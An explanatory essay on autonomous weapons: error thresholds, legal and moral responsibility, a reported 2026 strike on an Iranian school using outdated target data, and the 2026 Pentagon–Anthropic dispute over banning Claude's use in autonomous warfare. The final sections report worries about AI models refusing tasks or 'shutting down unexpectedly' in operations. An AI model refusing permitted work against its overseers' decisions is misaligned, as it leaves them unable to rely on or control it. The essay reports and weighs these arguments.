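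Engineers can measure the first two rows, and intelligence officers can estimate the deaths. Neither can work out how much weight each death should get. Let $w$ be the number of deaths on the commander's side that count as equal to one death in a lorry. The higher threshold is then better if

$$32 + 4w < 8 + 24w, \quad\text{so}\quad w > 1.2$$

Two commanders could agree on every test result and still disagree about the setting. One who counts every death equally should choose the lower threshold, while one who thinks soldiers should accept extra risk to spare civilians might set $w$ at 2 and choose the higher one.

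The choice of threshold still depends on the facts. If a missed launcher kills three people instead of four, the cut-off falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and the commander who counts deaths equally should switch to the higher threshold. Better software could reduce both kinds of error and may well be the best response to a table like this, but somebody would still have to choose its threshold.

Philosophers have debated the value of $w$, though not in this notation. In 2005 Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's fight against terrorism, ranked the safety of a state's own soldiers above that of foreign civilians in territory the state doesn't control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around the other side's civilians as around their own. The first view supports the lower threshold, and the second probably supports the higher one.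 The law of armed conflict doesn't settle the question, because it forbids excessive civilian harm without setting a value for $w$.

The disagreement changes if the launchers are aimed at a city. The deaths being weighed on both sides are then civilian, so nobody can argue that one group accepted the danger by joining the military.

Settings may also drift wider over time, because an army counts its own dead but may never learn who was in a lorry it struck 60 miles behind the front. Commanders who adjust their settings after each reported loss will therefore hear much more about missed threats than about wrong strikes. Patriot's rules became stricter in 2003, but only after its missiles had killed allied and American airmen, whose deaths the military could hardly overlook.

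### Who answers for a bad setting

If a developer supplies a weapon with a default threshold and nobody changes it, an engineer has in effect chosen $w$ for the commander. Several other people may also have contributed to a wrong strike:

| Person | A fault that person could answer for | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Concealing a known weakness in the target profile | The military approved the design |
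| Tester | Presenting summer results as if they covered winter | Nobody paid for winter tests |
| Approving official | Allowing use in conditions that nobody had tested | The test report looked complete |
| Commander | Drawing the search box without checking who lived there | The manual gave a very low error rate |
| Operator | Entering the wrong coordinates | The order came late and the screen was confusing |

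Each defence may be partly true. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

Criminal law covers only some of these faults. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. A commander who deliberately sends munitions to attack civilian buses commits a war crime, but one who carelessly sets the search area probably doesn't. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they should have known about them and failed to act. That rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a munition can't commit a crime.

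In the United States, developers have a separate protection under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Because the last condition covers only known dangers, it gives a company good reason to report a weakness it has found but little reason to look for more.

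The state itself is easier to hold responsible because nobody has to identify the guilty engineer or officer first. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for all the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. But victims often have no court in which to bring a claim, and compensation paid by the treasury may not change how the next commander sets a system's area limits.

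Some philosophers think the problem is moral as well as legal. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if nobody could predict or control it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. The programmer may have warned that the system could choose wrongly, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

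The reply is that people can be held responsible for choosing the settings and activating the weapon. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is at fault even if he doesn't know which child it will bite. Similarly, a commander who can't predict what a munition will strike knows this before launch, and can shrink the area, choose another weapon or call off the mission.

This reply seems right for weapons whose profiles and limits stay fixed after activation, though Sparrow's argument was mainly about other weapons. It makes people responsible for the risk they took, but not necessarily for every death that follows. If everyone chose sensible settings and the weapon still killed a family because of a freak sensor reading, there may be nobody to blame, as is sometimes the case when an artillery shell kills civilians. The reply is weaker if the commander who activated the weapon relied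 on a false error rate and so had no fair chance to judge the risk.

American policy puts responsibility mostly on the users. A defence official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Both positions are sensible but incomplete. Somebody in uniform should answer for each launch, but operators and commanders usually know least about when the recognition software fails, and the people who understand those failures best may be protected from lawsuits.

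The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot tactical director of April 2003 came close to being one. An Army board recommended a reprimand for an order the director gave under pressure, while using a system whose faults the Army had known about for years.

### A school on an old target list

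Even careful settings can fail if the information behind them is out of date at launch. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter summarising a Bloomberg investigation. People had chosen the coordinates and the missiles did not search for a target, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

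The death toll remains uncertain. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), members of Congress cite reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. They write that, if these reports are right, this was the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to American responsibility for the strike. Officers at US Central Command had generated the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of the naval base next door, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes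 satellite pictures that show the school and base as a single site in 2013, and a fence between them and a separate school entrance in 2016.

The information was about ten years old, and at least one person may have corrected it. RT's *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes an American analyst who identified the site as a school in 2019. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, and commanders never saw it. As a Russian state broadcaster, RT is a poor source on American conduct, but the detail fits the other accounts.

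Commanders may also have had a more general warning. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Consortium News, 2026) cites two CNN sources who said senior officers ignored warnings about the data out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. If so, the officers reduced a risk to their own campaign by accepting a larger one for people in Iran, much as a commander does by lowering a threshold.

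The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from human error. By September, according to Erfan, Bloomberg's sources were listing overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staffing cuts. These accounts are compatible, since accepting a computer's output without checking it is a human error. But neither supports the newsletter's headline, which blames AI alone.

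An outside general submitted a report in April, and Central Command had still not released it months later, according to Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the delay came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, KEYT reported. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. The main cause is fairly well established, but the responsibility of particular people is not, so the problem of many hands can evidently arise without an autonomous weapon.

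An area limit would not have helped, because planners would have drawn it from the same database. A weapon's time limit would not have helped either, because it counts from activation and takes no account of how old the information already is. Suppose that 1% of the military sites on a list become civilian each year. Out of 1,000 entries that nobody has checked for ten years, the expected number that are wrong is

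$$1000 \times (1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 96$$

If analysts had checked every entry within the past year, the figure would be at most 10. A rule against striking a fixed site without recent confirmation would put a time limit on the information. It would also leave some real bases standing on the first day of a war, and the attacker's own forces would bear that risk. Checking would have taken little effort here, because ordinary satellite pictures showed the fence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which seems hard to dispute if the reported findings are right.

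### A supplier's limit

Officials and commanders normally decide how a weapon may be used, within what its designers made possible. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over whether a supplier may also forbid uses that a customer could physically attempt with its product.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The ban was purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see how the military was using the model.

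In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said this came from knowledge of how the models fail and was not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

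Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

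The Pentagon's best argument is about dependence. An army that builds a system around Claude needs Claude to work in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic trains each new version. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the official justification, cited the company's ability to change the model and an occasion when one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold technology creates a risk even if it means well.

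Both points are reasonable. A company's directors are not elected, and their ban applied to every mission, whether the search area was an empty sea or a crowded town. But Anthropic was open about the limit, and the Pentagon could have bought something else. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeal hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". That concern is a reason for the Pentagon to be careful about Claude, but it is also very close to Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

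The ban was also narrower than it seemed from the public argument. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to plan 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That doesn't show that Claude had any part in choosing the school. Even if it had, a ban on autonomous warfare would not have prevented people from firing an ordinary missile at the wrong building.

In June, NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the new weapons directive, made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires contract terms to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's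 policies.

The law firm reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The quoted words are less definite. A single refusal may not be a pattern, and a written restriction that a company can't enforce doesn't disable anything. Still, a supplier with a large contract at stake would have good reason not to risk finding out whether the words apply to it. Companies may also become reluctant to tell the military where their systems are unreliable, which commanders need to know when they choose an area or a threshold.

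*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, a former official at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once the government is using it, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He would give that authority to Congress. Congress seems the best choice for setting permanent limits, since legislators answer to voters and don't have a product to sell or a battle to win. A supplier should still be free to refuse a sale and say why.

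### Two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and courts ruled in opposite ways on them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was still discussing work with the company on a newer model.

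On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority thought that training a new version to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about sabotage, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

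Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision appears to have been published by early December, so the second designation still stands. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its ban on autonomous warfare, since Lin also held that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.
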